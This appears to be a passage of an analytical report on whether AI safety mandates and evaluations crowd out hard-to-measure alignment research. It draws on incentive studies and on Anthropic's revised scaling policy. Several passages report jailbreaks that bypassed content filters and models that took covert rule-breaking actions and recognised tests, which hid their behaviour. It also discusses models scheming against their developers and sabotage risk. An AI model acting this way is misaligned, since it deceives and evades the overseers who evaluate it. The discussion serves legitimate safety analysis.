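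Cheaper measured work could also have the opposite effect. Suppose automation lowers the cost of each unit by 0.5, but the work still takes as much of the researchers' attention. A developer under no legal duty would then raise its measured work from 0.12 to 0.71 and cut its unmeasured work from 0.95 to 0.71.

Whether agents save attention depends partly on how much checking their work needs. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that no benchmark can score. When developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that human reviewers overlook. A large volume of output also pressures reviewers to hurry. A developer might then need its best theorists to review what its agents produce.

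People who think that alignment mainly needs more experiments will worry less about this. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field needs many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following instructions rather than one clever insight, and that AI can help but is no "magic bullet". If that is right, agents are making the most important work easier. Carlsmith gives a reason for hope even to those who value conceptual research more, since automated experiments could test oversight methods that would then help people judge conceptual work. Agents could, for example, run the string theory experiment many times.

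When a careful evaluation took a skilled team several weeks, a developer's thick safety report gave officials at least some evidence that skilled people had spent time thinking about the model. AI agents can produce the same report with much less human attention, and officials may not be able to tell the difference.

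## Tests of the theory in schools, health care, factories and regulation

Safety mandates on AI developers are too new to have produced much evidence of their side effects. But employers, insurers and governments have often rewarded one part of a job and ignored the rest, and economists have measured the effect on the unrewarded work. In some cases it got worse, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts when tasks are substitutes, while in others it stayed the same or improved.

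### Hidden defects in Chinese factories

The test closest to the model comes from five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, offered 126 workers a bonus for producing more, worth about 40% of base pay. The firms inspected quality only lightly and could not trace a faulty unit to the person who made it. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who made it.

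The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Most of both increases came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, who produced 29% more with a defect rate 97% higher. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in their defect rate. Hong and colleagues again found a significant trade-off only among flat-wage workers in the version they published in 2018.

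The piece-rate workers were probably close to their top speed before the experiment began. In the model, they would also have already given up some quality for speed, so the bonus had less quality left to displace. A study that begins after strong incentives are in place can therefore miss earlier displacement.

How much a near-doubling of the defect rate hurts the firm depends on how common defects were before. Suppose a flat-wage worker makes 100 clocks, 2 of them faulty, and with the bonus makes 129, about 5 of them faulty. The firm gains 26 good clocks and 3 bad ones, so (ignoring the cost of the bonus) it loses only if a bad clock costs it more than about eight good ones earn. If 10 of the original 100 were faulty, the firm would gain about 14 good clocks and 15 bad ones, and would lose even if a bad clock cost slightly less than a good one earns. As in the displacement test, we can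 conclude little from a drop in unrewarded work until we know what that work is worth.

Hong and colleagues think that most earlier studies found little displacement because the employer could see the unrewarded work. In a previous experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and workers did not sacrifice quality for a bonus. At Safelite, the windscreen company that switched to piece rates, installers had to redo faulty work at their own expense.

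Another of their examples involves expert judgement. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit reports on time, the reports arrived faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not get worse, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

### Teachers in Kenya and India

Holmström and Milgrom used schoolteachers to illustrate their theory, and two large experiments have tested it in schools, with different results. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 Kenyan primary schools, half of which were randomly assigned to a prize scheme. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity gave suits, tea sets and bed linen to teachers at the schools whose pupils did best or improved most on district exams. A prize was worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. To discourage teachers from pushing out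 weak pupils, the scoring formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam.

By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula, enough to move an average pupil up about nine percentile points. About two-thirds of this gain came from more pupils sitting the exam, which doesn't in itself teach them anything. Among pupils who sat it, scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate exam with no prizes for teachers and mostly written answers instead of multiple choice, the estimated effect was close to zero. But the estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the two exams is not statistically significant.

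Kenyan teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they were still absent about one day in five and set no more homework. The gain in the formula score disappeared after the prizes ended. The teachers had apparently found an easy way to raise the score without neglecting anything that the researchers measured. This is closer to the earlier example of a company polishing its safety report than to displacement.

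Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a larger experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on how much their own pupils improved in mathematics and language. In another 100, it depended on the whole school's improvement, and teachers in a third 100 received no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

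After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, subjects for which teachers received no bonus. The gains were about as large on unfamiliar questions that tested understanding as on textbook exercises, so drilling is unlikely to explain them. Teachers were absent as often as before but taught more when they were present.

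Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that pupils' progress in mathematics and language accounted for nearly all of their progress in the other two subjects. Teachers do not seem to have taught science any differently, but their pupils could read better and so learned more from the same lessons. The tasks were therefore complements in their results, though not necessarily in the teachers' effort. If evaluations help alignment theorists in a similar way, theoretical work could become more productive even if the developer did no more of it.

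Muralidharan and Sundararaman also point out that incentives do less harm where people were making little effort to begin with. An earlier survey had found that a quarter of India's teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were teaching, so extra work on mathematics could come out of idle time rather than other lessons.

Low effort cannot explain why the Kenyan results were different, because absence was nearly as common in Kenya as in India. The size of the reward cannot explain it either, since a Kenyan prize was worth roughly 2% to 4% of a year's salary. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that individual rewards encourage real teaching, while rewards based on a school's average encourage shortcuts. Individual bonuses worked better in India, where they raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, but school-wide bonuses still raised them by 0.15. Teachers'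 training may also have differed. The Kenyan formula also gave schools an unusually easy way to score points, because a pupil who guessed the answers earned more than one who stayed at home.

### Doctors in Britain and California

In 2004, the United Kingdom began linking up to a quarter of family doctors' income to quality targets, such as recording the blood pressure of patients with heart disease. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues followed 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They compared 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones. To predict how each would have developed without the scheme, they used its trend from the three years before doctors learned the targets.

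In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities exceeded their predicted levels, some by more than 30 percentage points. The unrewarded activities stayed on trend overall. By the third year, unrewarded tests and checks were 5.6% below the predicted level, and unrewarded prescribing had also fallen below prediction, though less consistently. Most of this care was still improving, but more slowly than before. The share of patients with peripheral arterial disease who had a cholesterol test on record rose from 31% before the scheme to 54%, but the earlier trend would have taken it to about 64%.

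The scheme began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no unaffected practices for comparison. Six of the 23 rewarded activities were also significantly below their predictions by the third year, which neglect of unrewarded work cannot explain. The predictions may have been too optimistic, since rapid improvement rarely continues at the same pace. Some of the first-year gains may also have reflected better record-keeping. Five of the six largest increases were in recording whether patients smoked, and doctors may previously have asked without writing down the answer.

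Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, studied medical groups in California after the insurer PacifiCare began rewarding them for certain kinds of care and five other insurers joined in. They compared these groups with PacifiCare groups in Oregon and Washington that received no such rewards. Relative to those groups, cervical cancer screening in California rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year of the joint programme and by 6 in the second. Breast cancer screening hardly changed. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the programmes caused neither a major improvement in quality nor a notable disruption.

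That conclusion is fair for the full set of measures, but chlamydia screening, which was not rewarded, fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the Northwest under PacifiCare's own programme and by 5.3 in the first year of the joint one. Mullen and colleagues had expected it to rise, because a clinic that sets up automatic reminders for one kind of screening can easily add another. They suggest that even this small extra step took effort and earned no reward. Once insurers began to pay for chlamydia screening in 2004, the rate in California rose again, although the comparison with the Northwest does not clearly confirm a recovery.

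The British reward was much larger. PacifiCare's own programme offered an average medical group at most about $30,000 a year for clinical quality, to share among its doctors, while a single British doctor could earn about £31,000. California's joint programme offered roughly ten times as much as PacifiCare's, but probably still a smaller share of a doctor's income than the British one.

### Nursing homes and factory pollution

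Disclosure rules are closer to the state AI laws than bonuses are. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) examines what happened when the United States published nursing homes' scores for some aspects of care but not others. The published scores improved and the unpublished ones got worse. The government paid no bonus, but customers began using the scores to choose a home, which gave managers a reason to raise them.

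Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality. The same staff may have shifted their attention to other tasks. A regulator who watched only budgets and headcount could miss such a shift, which is a weakness in the EU code's requirement that AI developers allocate appropriate resources to managing risk. A company could keep its theory group fully staffed while the group's members spent their days reviewing evaluation reports.

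In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to quality scores as strongly as for-profit ones. Both improved what the scores measured and let less visible quality slip. Nonprofit status is only a rough guide to what managers care about, but the finding is a reason not to assume that an AI company founded for the sake of safety would avoid the same problem.

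Inspections may have a shorter effect. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes improved in several important respects when inspectors came, but dropped nearly all of these improvements as soon as the inspection ended. The inspectors' ratings still helped predict which homes were better. An AI developer that must report on each new model might similarly test more before a release and return to normal afterwards. Any displacement of unmeasurable alignment work would then also be brief, though a theorist might find it hard to resume a difficult line of thought after a month away.

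The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter limits on factories in counties with dirty air, but these limits do not cover what those factories put into rivers. Matthew Gibson's 2019 paper on pollution substitution found that regulated plants raised their ratio of water to air emissions by 177%. Air emissions also rose at the same firms' plants that did not face the stricter limits.

The 177% figure overstates how much pollution moved into water. The ratio would rise by that amount if a plant cut its air emissions by 64% and left its water emissions unchanged. Displacement is also unusually easy to find in pollution, because waste that a plant captures before it leaves the chimney has to go somewhere. An AI developer that runs more evaluations need not do less of its other safety work.

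### The paperwork of American scientists

Research under compliance duties should be the closest parallel to alignment work, but the best-known evidence measures how researchers spend their time rather than their results. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, has surveyed scientists who lead federally funded projects. On average, they estimated that administrative requirements took up 42% of their research time on these projects in 2005 and 2012, and 44% in 2018. These requirements include writing proposals and progress reports, managing budgets and obtaining approval for experiments on people or animals.

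These figures don't establish how much research is lost to paperwork, although people often take them to mean that it destroys nearly half of American science. The loss could be smaller, since some of this work is useful to the research itself. A scientist who writes a proposal, for example, has to decide what to test and why. And if scientists do paperwork late in the day, when they can no longer think hard, removing an hour of forms would not add an hour of good research. The loss could also be larger than the share suggests if paperwork keeps interrupting people who need long stretches of concentration.

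Administration's share of project time can also rise while research time increases. A scientist who spends 30 hours a week on a project and 42% of them on administration has about 17 hours left for research, while one who spends 35 hours and 44% has nearly 20. The surveys also report an average, but the case against a new rule depends on how much research an additional hour of compliance displaces. If a university hires an administrator to handle the new form, it may displace very little.

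The scientists were also judging paperwork that many of them resent, which gives them a reason to exaggerate its harm. In the Kenyan experiment, 75% of the teachers interviewed said that they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no difference between prize schools and the others. The teachers may have exaggerated the benefit to please the people who gave out the prizes. AI researchers who describe how a mandate has affected their work could exaggerate either its harm or its benefit.

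### Why displacement appears in some places and not others

The table puts the cases with the largest rewards, relative to pay, near the top.

| Study | Reward | How the tasks were connected | Who could see the unrewarded work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, flat-wage workers | About 40% of base pay | Speed and care competed for the same minutes | Secret inspectors | Much worse |
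| Doran and colleagues | Up to 25% of income | Same doctors, same appointments | Practices, in their own records | Slightly below trend by year three |
| Mullen and colleagues | Modest at first, then about ten times larger | Some shared reminder systems | The insurer and the public | One kind of screening fell, most care changed little |
| Glewwe and colleagues | Prizes worth about 2–4% of a year's pay | Same subjects, different style of exam | The charity, through its own exam | No clear change |
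| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | About 3% of a year's pay | Reading and mathematics helped in other subjects | Researchers, through extra tests | Better |
| Lu | More customers | Same staff | Not the customers | Worse |

Larger rewards mostly go with more displacement, as the model predicts. Small rewards may not change behaviour, in which case they displace nothing. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite experiments in New York and Tennessee in which teacher bonuses failed to raise even the rewarded scores. Non-financial incentives can also direct attention. In the Chinese factories, an encouraging letter with no bonus attached raised output by 9%.

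In some cases, whether tasks compete for the same time seems to matter more than money. A worker who assembles clocks faster has less time to check each one and no spare hours, whereas the Indian teachers had plenty of unused time. The British doctors were in between, because a practice could hire nurses or reorganise its appointments to meet the targets, but computer prompts about rewarded care also appeared during consultations. It therefore matters how easily an AI developer can add staff who can do evaluations.

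In India, better reading improved science scores because the skills are complementary. In the Californian clinics, however, cervical and chlamydia screening shared patients and probably equipment, but one rose while the other fell. Tasks that look complementary to an outsider may still compete for the attention of whoever organises them.

Chlamydia screening also complicates Hong and colleagues' argument about visibility, since PacifiCare tracked and published the screening rate, yet this did not protect the work. Visibility probably helps most when the observer can act on what they see, as a factory manager can with a careless worker.

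Six studies are too few to separate these influences. The factories combined a large reward, fixed time and hidden quality, while the Indian schools had a small reward, slack time and subjects where learning one helped with the others, so the difference in results cannot be confidently attributed to just one of these factors.

### The work that nobody could measure

All of the unrewarded work in these studies was measurable. Hong and colleagues describe quality as unobservable, but they mean that the employer could not observe it. An inspector could still check whether a clock worked. The Indian researchers could use tests to measure learning in science. Neither teaching experiment had a measure of curiosity, which opponents of test-based pay had feared losing.

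Doran and colleagues show how this selection happens. They began with 428 possible indicators of good care and ended with 42. They dropped some because guidelines had changed or because the activity was not part of every practice's job, but they also dropped any that a practice's electronic records could not show. Even the original 428 came from published standards, so they were unlikely to include whether a doctor noticed that a patient was frightened or thought twice about an odd symptom.

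Suppose the scheme led a doctor to spend one minute less of a ten-minute appointment listening to the patient, and to use that minute to record whether the patient smoked. The study would show an improvement in rewarded care and no change in unrewarded care. It would detect displacement only if the minute came from an activity that leaves a record.

Health officials in the London borough of Tower Hamlets let GP practices leave the national Quality and Outcomes Framework without losing money and join a local scheme that promoted more holistic care, and 29 of 36 practices left. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) assessed the change with the national scheme's own performance data. These data can show whether the practices that left did worse on the old targets, but not whether their patients received the more holistic care that was the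 reason for leaving. The practices' choice is weak evidence that many doctors thought the targets were crowding out other care, or at least that they disliked the targets.

This bias probably makes displacement look smaller than it is. People have some reason to protect work that others might notice, even if nobody pays for it, and less reason to protect work that leaves no trace. The journal referees, for example, kept up the work that the editor could attribute to them and cut back on the work that was anonymous.

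The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, people do unrewarded work because they like it, and they may most like the work that is hardest to measure. A doctor who went into medicine to talk to patients might skip a cholesterol check rather than a conversation. We can't settle this with the existing data because they don't cover unmeasured work. Studies that find no displacement are therefore only weak evidence that conceptual alignment research would be safe from it, but the lack of data on such research is not evidence of harm.

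### What carries over to a few large AI developers

The British scheme is probably the best guide to how a legal minimum works. Doctors earned nothing more once they passed the upper threshold for a target, and most practices passed most of these thresholds in the first year. Rewarded care then levelled off, as the model of a floor predicts. But unrewarded care fell below its trend only in the two years that followed. If AI developers respond on a similar schedule, seeing no displacement in the first year of California's law would be weak evidence that the law causes none.

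The incentives in the state AI laws look weaker than the ones that caused displacement elsewhere, since the penalties are small and the laws add little to what the large developers already published. This suggests that the laws will displace little unmeasured work. The EU code is more worrying because its testing duties are heavier and its fines are larger.

AI companies may also resemble the factories that already paid piece rates, because they reward staff for shipping models and scoring well on benchmarks. If those rewards displaced conceptual research years ago, studying only the effects of a mandate would make measurable incentives wrongly appear harmless.

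The numbers from these studies are harder to apply to AI. Doran and colleagues could average over 148 practices, which is what a health minister needs, because no single practice matters much to the country. There are only a handful of leading AI developers. If nine of them kept their theorists and the tenth reassigned all of its own, the average loss would be modest, but the tenth might be the company with the most capable model. With so few companies, all subject to similar laws at about the same time, nobody will be able to run an experiment like those in Kenya and India. The evidence will have to come from the companies' internal records of who worked on what and from the accounts of people who were there.

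## Whether evaluation work has displaced alignment work at AI companies

The fullest account from inside an AI company concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which bases the safeguards required for a model on what the model can do. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy that the company released in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that he wanted the change partly because the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

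Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was voluntary, but it resembled a strict mandate. It describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a set threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place or stop.

### What the old policy did to safety work

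Karnofsky thinks the policy gave Anthropic better protection against jailbreaks than it would otherwise have had. Researchers built filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. They prioritized this work largely because of the policy. It also required cooperation from many departments. Engineers had to run the filters cheaply inside the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to install the same protections. Karnofsky expects that without a public goal supported by leadership, only some people would have cared and the protection would have been weak.

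He is less sure that it was worth the effort, and concedes in a footnote that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time. Commenters on the post also dispute how much the filters achieve. One argues that about ten hours of work is enough to jailbreak any model. The commenter had cited a result from a researcher, who replied that it concerned a chemical weapon, which the filters did not then cover. The researcher added that getting past the biological filters had taken more like 40 hours, and that the weakness had since been fixed.

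The effect on information security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company put a lot of work into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small fixes that protect against all sorts of attack. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern, except that this work was neglected because the policy did not mention it, even though most of it was probably quite easy to check.

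Karnofsky also warns that safety-minded employees do much of the work that such policies create, which may take them away from their top priorities. He describes this as a general danger of demanding policies and does not estimate how many hours Anthropic lost. None of his examples involves conceptual alignment research.

A smaller incident shows how a deadline can compete with quality. According to Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (2026), the company finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were trying to bring out more of the model's abilities. The company extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy to avoid rushed tests. An inspector could easily have spotted the missed deadline but might not have noticed a rushed evaluation.

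The most serious problem Karnofsky describes is pressure on the risk assessments. The policy's higher levels seemed to require protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such protection by then without pausing development or slowing it almost to a halt. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, however.

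The test results were inconclusive enough for that pressure to matter. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

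Like Heinz's managers near a bonus threshold, a company facing a pause has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour. This problem differs from displacement because the company could do so without taking any researchers off other work.

### What replaced the old commitments

Version 3 dropped the implied promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

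The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals against which the company publicly grades itself. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. These reports cover some models that only its own staff use. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside party must review a report only if two conditions are both met: the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and Anthropic has redacted a significant part of the report.

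Anthropic replaced what contract theory calls a high-powered incentive with a low-powered one. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to motivate people enough without the threat of a pause. He also argues that people try harder for a goal they can reach, as a runner goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

Later revisions gave outsiders a larger role. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. The Trust appoints some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, which had already reviewed several risk reports over the previous year, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. EconoTimes'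 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

### How Anthropic graded its own goals

Anthropic's first set of goals dates from February 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) and *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed or changed goals, record what happened to them.

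| Goal | Original deadline | Outcome by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three unusually ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Began two, and had prototypes of both by September 30 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, then set no further goal |
| Propose policies for managing AI risk across the industry | July 1, 2026 | Counted as complete on July 8 |
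| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants can | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired without a replacement |

One change supports Karnofsky's case for flexibility. In May, Anthropic postponed part of an ambitious security project by four and a half months so that staff could work on general security improvements, the ordinary fixes that he thinks the old policy neglected. A binding deadline would have given the company more reason to finish the ambitious project first.

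The last two rows are less encouraging. The jailbreak goal had a clear criterion for success. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the people who had entered its reward programme for finding weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took one or two days, while the human attempts had taken weeks or months.

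The constitution is Anthropic's published account of the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. To meet its alignment goal, the company had to keep the constitution current, review its training data for conflicts with it, assess how the models behave and thoroughly test its arguments that they are aligned. Anthropic was satisfied with its work on the first three, but it tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended. The review of training data found nothing that existing checks had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. In October, Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsiders which goals are most effective for alignment, so alignment now has no dated goal, although security, safeguards and policy still do.

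The multitask model predicts this pattern, because the goal that slipped was the one that depended on the quality of arguments. But two goals are very little evidence, and a company can retire a goal without stopping the work. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment, and dropping a check that never finds anything is sensible. Perhaps nobody knows how to write a useful goal with a deadline for alignment research, in which case a regulator would have the same difficulty.

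### Whether flexibility serves safety or the company

Some critics think the new policy mainly suits Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finds almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objects to the reasoning behind the change. The commenter argues that if the prospect of a pause pressured Anthropic to understate its risks, that is a reason to doubt that the company can govern itself, and that removing the pause leaves it free to release dangerous models. Another commenter reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and regards the change as a broken promise.

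Karnofsky replies that he never favoured a careful company pausing alone while others raced ahead, and that the policy always allowed for revision. He admits that Anthropic is responsible for making the policy sound firmer than that.

Readers have reason for caution because he works for Anthropic, led the rewrite, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in it. One commenter was astonished that the discussion had largely ignored such conflicts. But parts of his account do not flatter him or his employer. He accepts some of the blame for goals he now considers unachievable, and he agrees that society cannot leave managing AI risk to companies.

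Williams and Freund, who analyzed the change for the research organization GovAI, were rather negative about it at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its goals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry, finding that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

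Karnofsky's complaint about the policy may be self-serving, but his examples are specific enough to take seriously. They matter for mandates because laws are hard to change. He began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to change a policy that his own company controlled. A legislature would probably take longer to repeal a testing duty that turned out to waste researchers' time.

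The old RSP required specific safeguards and could have halted the company's main business, so it is more like the EU code, which sets detailed testing duties, than like the state laws.

### Where the field's talent went

Another participant in the comments argues that plans like the RSP harmed the whole field far more than they harmed Anthropic. In 2023, people worried about AI could campaign for immediate limits on its development. They could also persuade companies and governments to promise action if models became dangerous, which required someone to build tests for that danger. The participant, who admits to being unsure, thinks that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went to evaluations and conditional promises, and that the effort was largely wasted.

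Several people disagreed. Karnofsky replied that interest in evaluations predated conditional promises and that most people in AI safety work on neither. Another commenter pointed out that work on understanding and reducing misalignment had continued throughout.

A commenter from METR responded to the charge about talent by claiming that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Someone else then named 14 METR employees with a history in the field. The METR commenter excluded most of them because they had been students, had done the work part-time or had been in grantmaking or policy, but accepted that the original claim was an overstatement. By comparison, the commenter could name 30 people at Anthropic who had already worked on technical safety elsewhere, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them.

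The two sides were partly talking about different things. The participant who gave the 60% figure considers technical safety research one of the less valuable uses of extra people and regrets the loss of organizers and communicators. Even if 60% were right, evaluations would not necessarily have displaced alignment research, because the people who built tests might otherwise have lobbied politicians.

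The same participant first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP. Karnofsky answered that the policy had organized a lot of work without being the reason for it, and the participant lowered the estimate to between 15% and 20%. The participant also thinks almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic. If both estimates are right, the policy drove about 8% to 10% of the field's work. Some of that share was security and communications work.

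All these numbers are guesses by people with strong views, and there seem to be no good public data on hiring or grants to replace them. In the 2025 staff count described earlier, about one in six technical safety staff worked at organizations that mainly do evaluations. That is far below 60%, though the count left out funding and policy work. It also doesn't show what the evaluators would have done otherwise. METR hired at least one person straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science, so evaluation jobs have probably brought in some people who would not have joined the field to do theory.

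At least one prominent researcher has moved from alignment to evaluation, as critics fear. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, whose main job was to evaluate models. One commenter calls his departure from alignment theory a turning point for the field. But he joined a government body, so his move was not the result of a duty imposed on developers, and he may have had other reasons to stop working on theory.

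### Evaluations and the campaign for regulation

A 2026 essay, *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, makes a related argument that evaluations have crowded out efforts to pass laws. It relies on a planning document from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The document assumes that regulation will require independent audits, and action when an evaluation gives cause for concern. The essay responds that no such regulation exists, and its author knows of no company that has had to hold back a model because of an outside evaluation. On this view, evaluators depend on laws that other people must campaign for, while taking the money and attention that the campaign needs.

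The author also thinks that evaluations wrongly place the burden of proof on outsiders. If outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, a company can carry on until they succeed, even though experts disagree about whether the technology could kill everyone. The author would make the company prove that its research is safe. Anthropic's current recommendations for the industry come closer to this, because each developer would make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe.

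Several replies cite existing regulation, including the EU code's requirement to use outside evaluators. This answers Apollo's first assumption better than its second, because the state laws mostly do not require companies to act on what they find.

A stronger reply is that legislators can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. Karnofsky has found in policy discussions that it is much easier to require what developers already do. Much of the regulation that has passed, or come close, calls for companies to have something like an RSP. If that is right, evaluations complement regulation by making it easier to write.

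One commenter who partly agrees with the essay warns that an evaluator who correctly tells an official that a particular model can't yet cause a catastrophe may still leave the official too relaxed about the next model.

The author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and recommends it to donors who now fund evaluations. Evaluators have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Neither the essay nor the replies give figures for how much money or staff time moved from campaigning to evaluations. Someone who thinks legislation is the best protection against catastrophe could reasonably regret any such shift, but it would not show whether evaluations had displaced alignment research.

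The essay is more convincing when it questions the evaluators' independence. It quotes METR's chief executive as admitting that the group's early work did not provide meaningful oversight, because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to warn anyone. METR's new arrangement with Anthropic solves part of that problem, since METR will publish its assessments, but METR still needs the company's permission to work there.

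### Alignment research that grew out of evaluations

If evaluations and alignment research are complements, we would expect some alignment work to have started with an evaluation result. The best example is the finding that models can recognize tests, because researchers then have to work out how much they can infer from a model's good behaviour in a test.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that testing a model only in its final form, shortly before release, is limited partly because models can recognize tests. It also argues that such tests miss dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

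Apollo has also worked on reducing the behaviour it tests for. In 2025, after an evaluation revealed that models took covert actions such as hiding information or secretly breaking rules, Apollo helped OpenAI train two models not to do so. In one of them, the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But further evaluations showed that the trained models recognized tests more often, which explained part of the improvement and made the result hard to interpret.

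Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company should try to verify or disprove the company's safety claims, especially the claim that its models are not scheming, meaning covertly working against their developers. This would go well beyond running standard tests, because to disprove a claim about a model's hidden aims, evaluators would need to find the weak step in an argument, which is close to conceptual alignment research. METR's commenter similarly lists independent criticism of alignment methods among the group's purposes. Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is best known for testing models, but their paper on automating alignment research is largely conceptual.

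In one case at Anthropic, too, the weakness of an evaluation led to more reasoning about alignment. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it found that possibility increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore also published a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work and why it thought the risk acceptable. The old RSP would have required a written case of this kind only once a model had crossed the threshold.

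Reporting requirements can also help. Karnofsky worked on the report that justified Anthropic's safeguards in May 2025 and found it useful because collecting information from across the company showed where the protections were weakest. Staff who later wanted to change the filters often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A reporting requirement can therefore make people think, if someone inside the company cares about the findings.

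These examples show that evaluations can make alignment research more valuable, but in Holmström and Milgrom's model a developer will do more of it only if evaluations also make it easier. Evaluations do make experimental alignment research easier, for example by supplying test environments. The benefit to conceptual work is less certain. An AI model that recognizes when it is being tested gives theorists a good question, but they still need time to think about it, and the people best placed to do so may be writing the next evaluation.

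### OpenAI's safety teams

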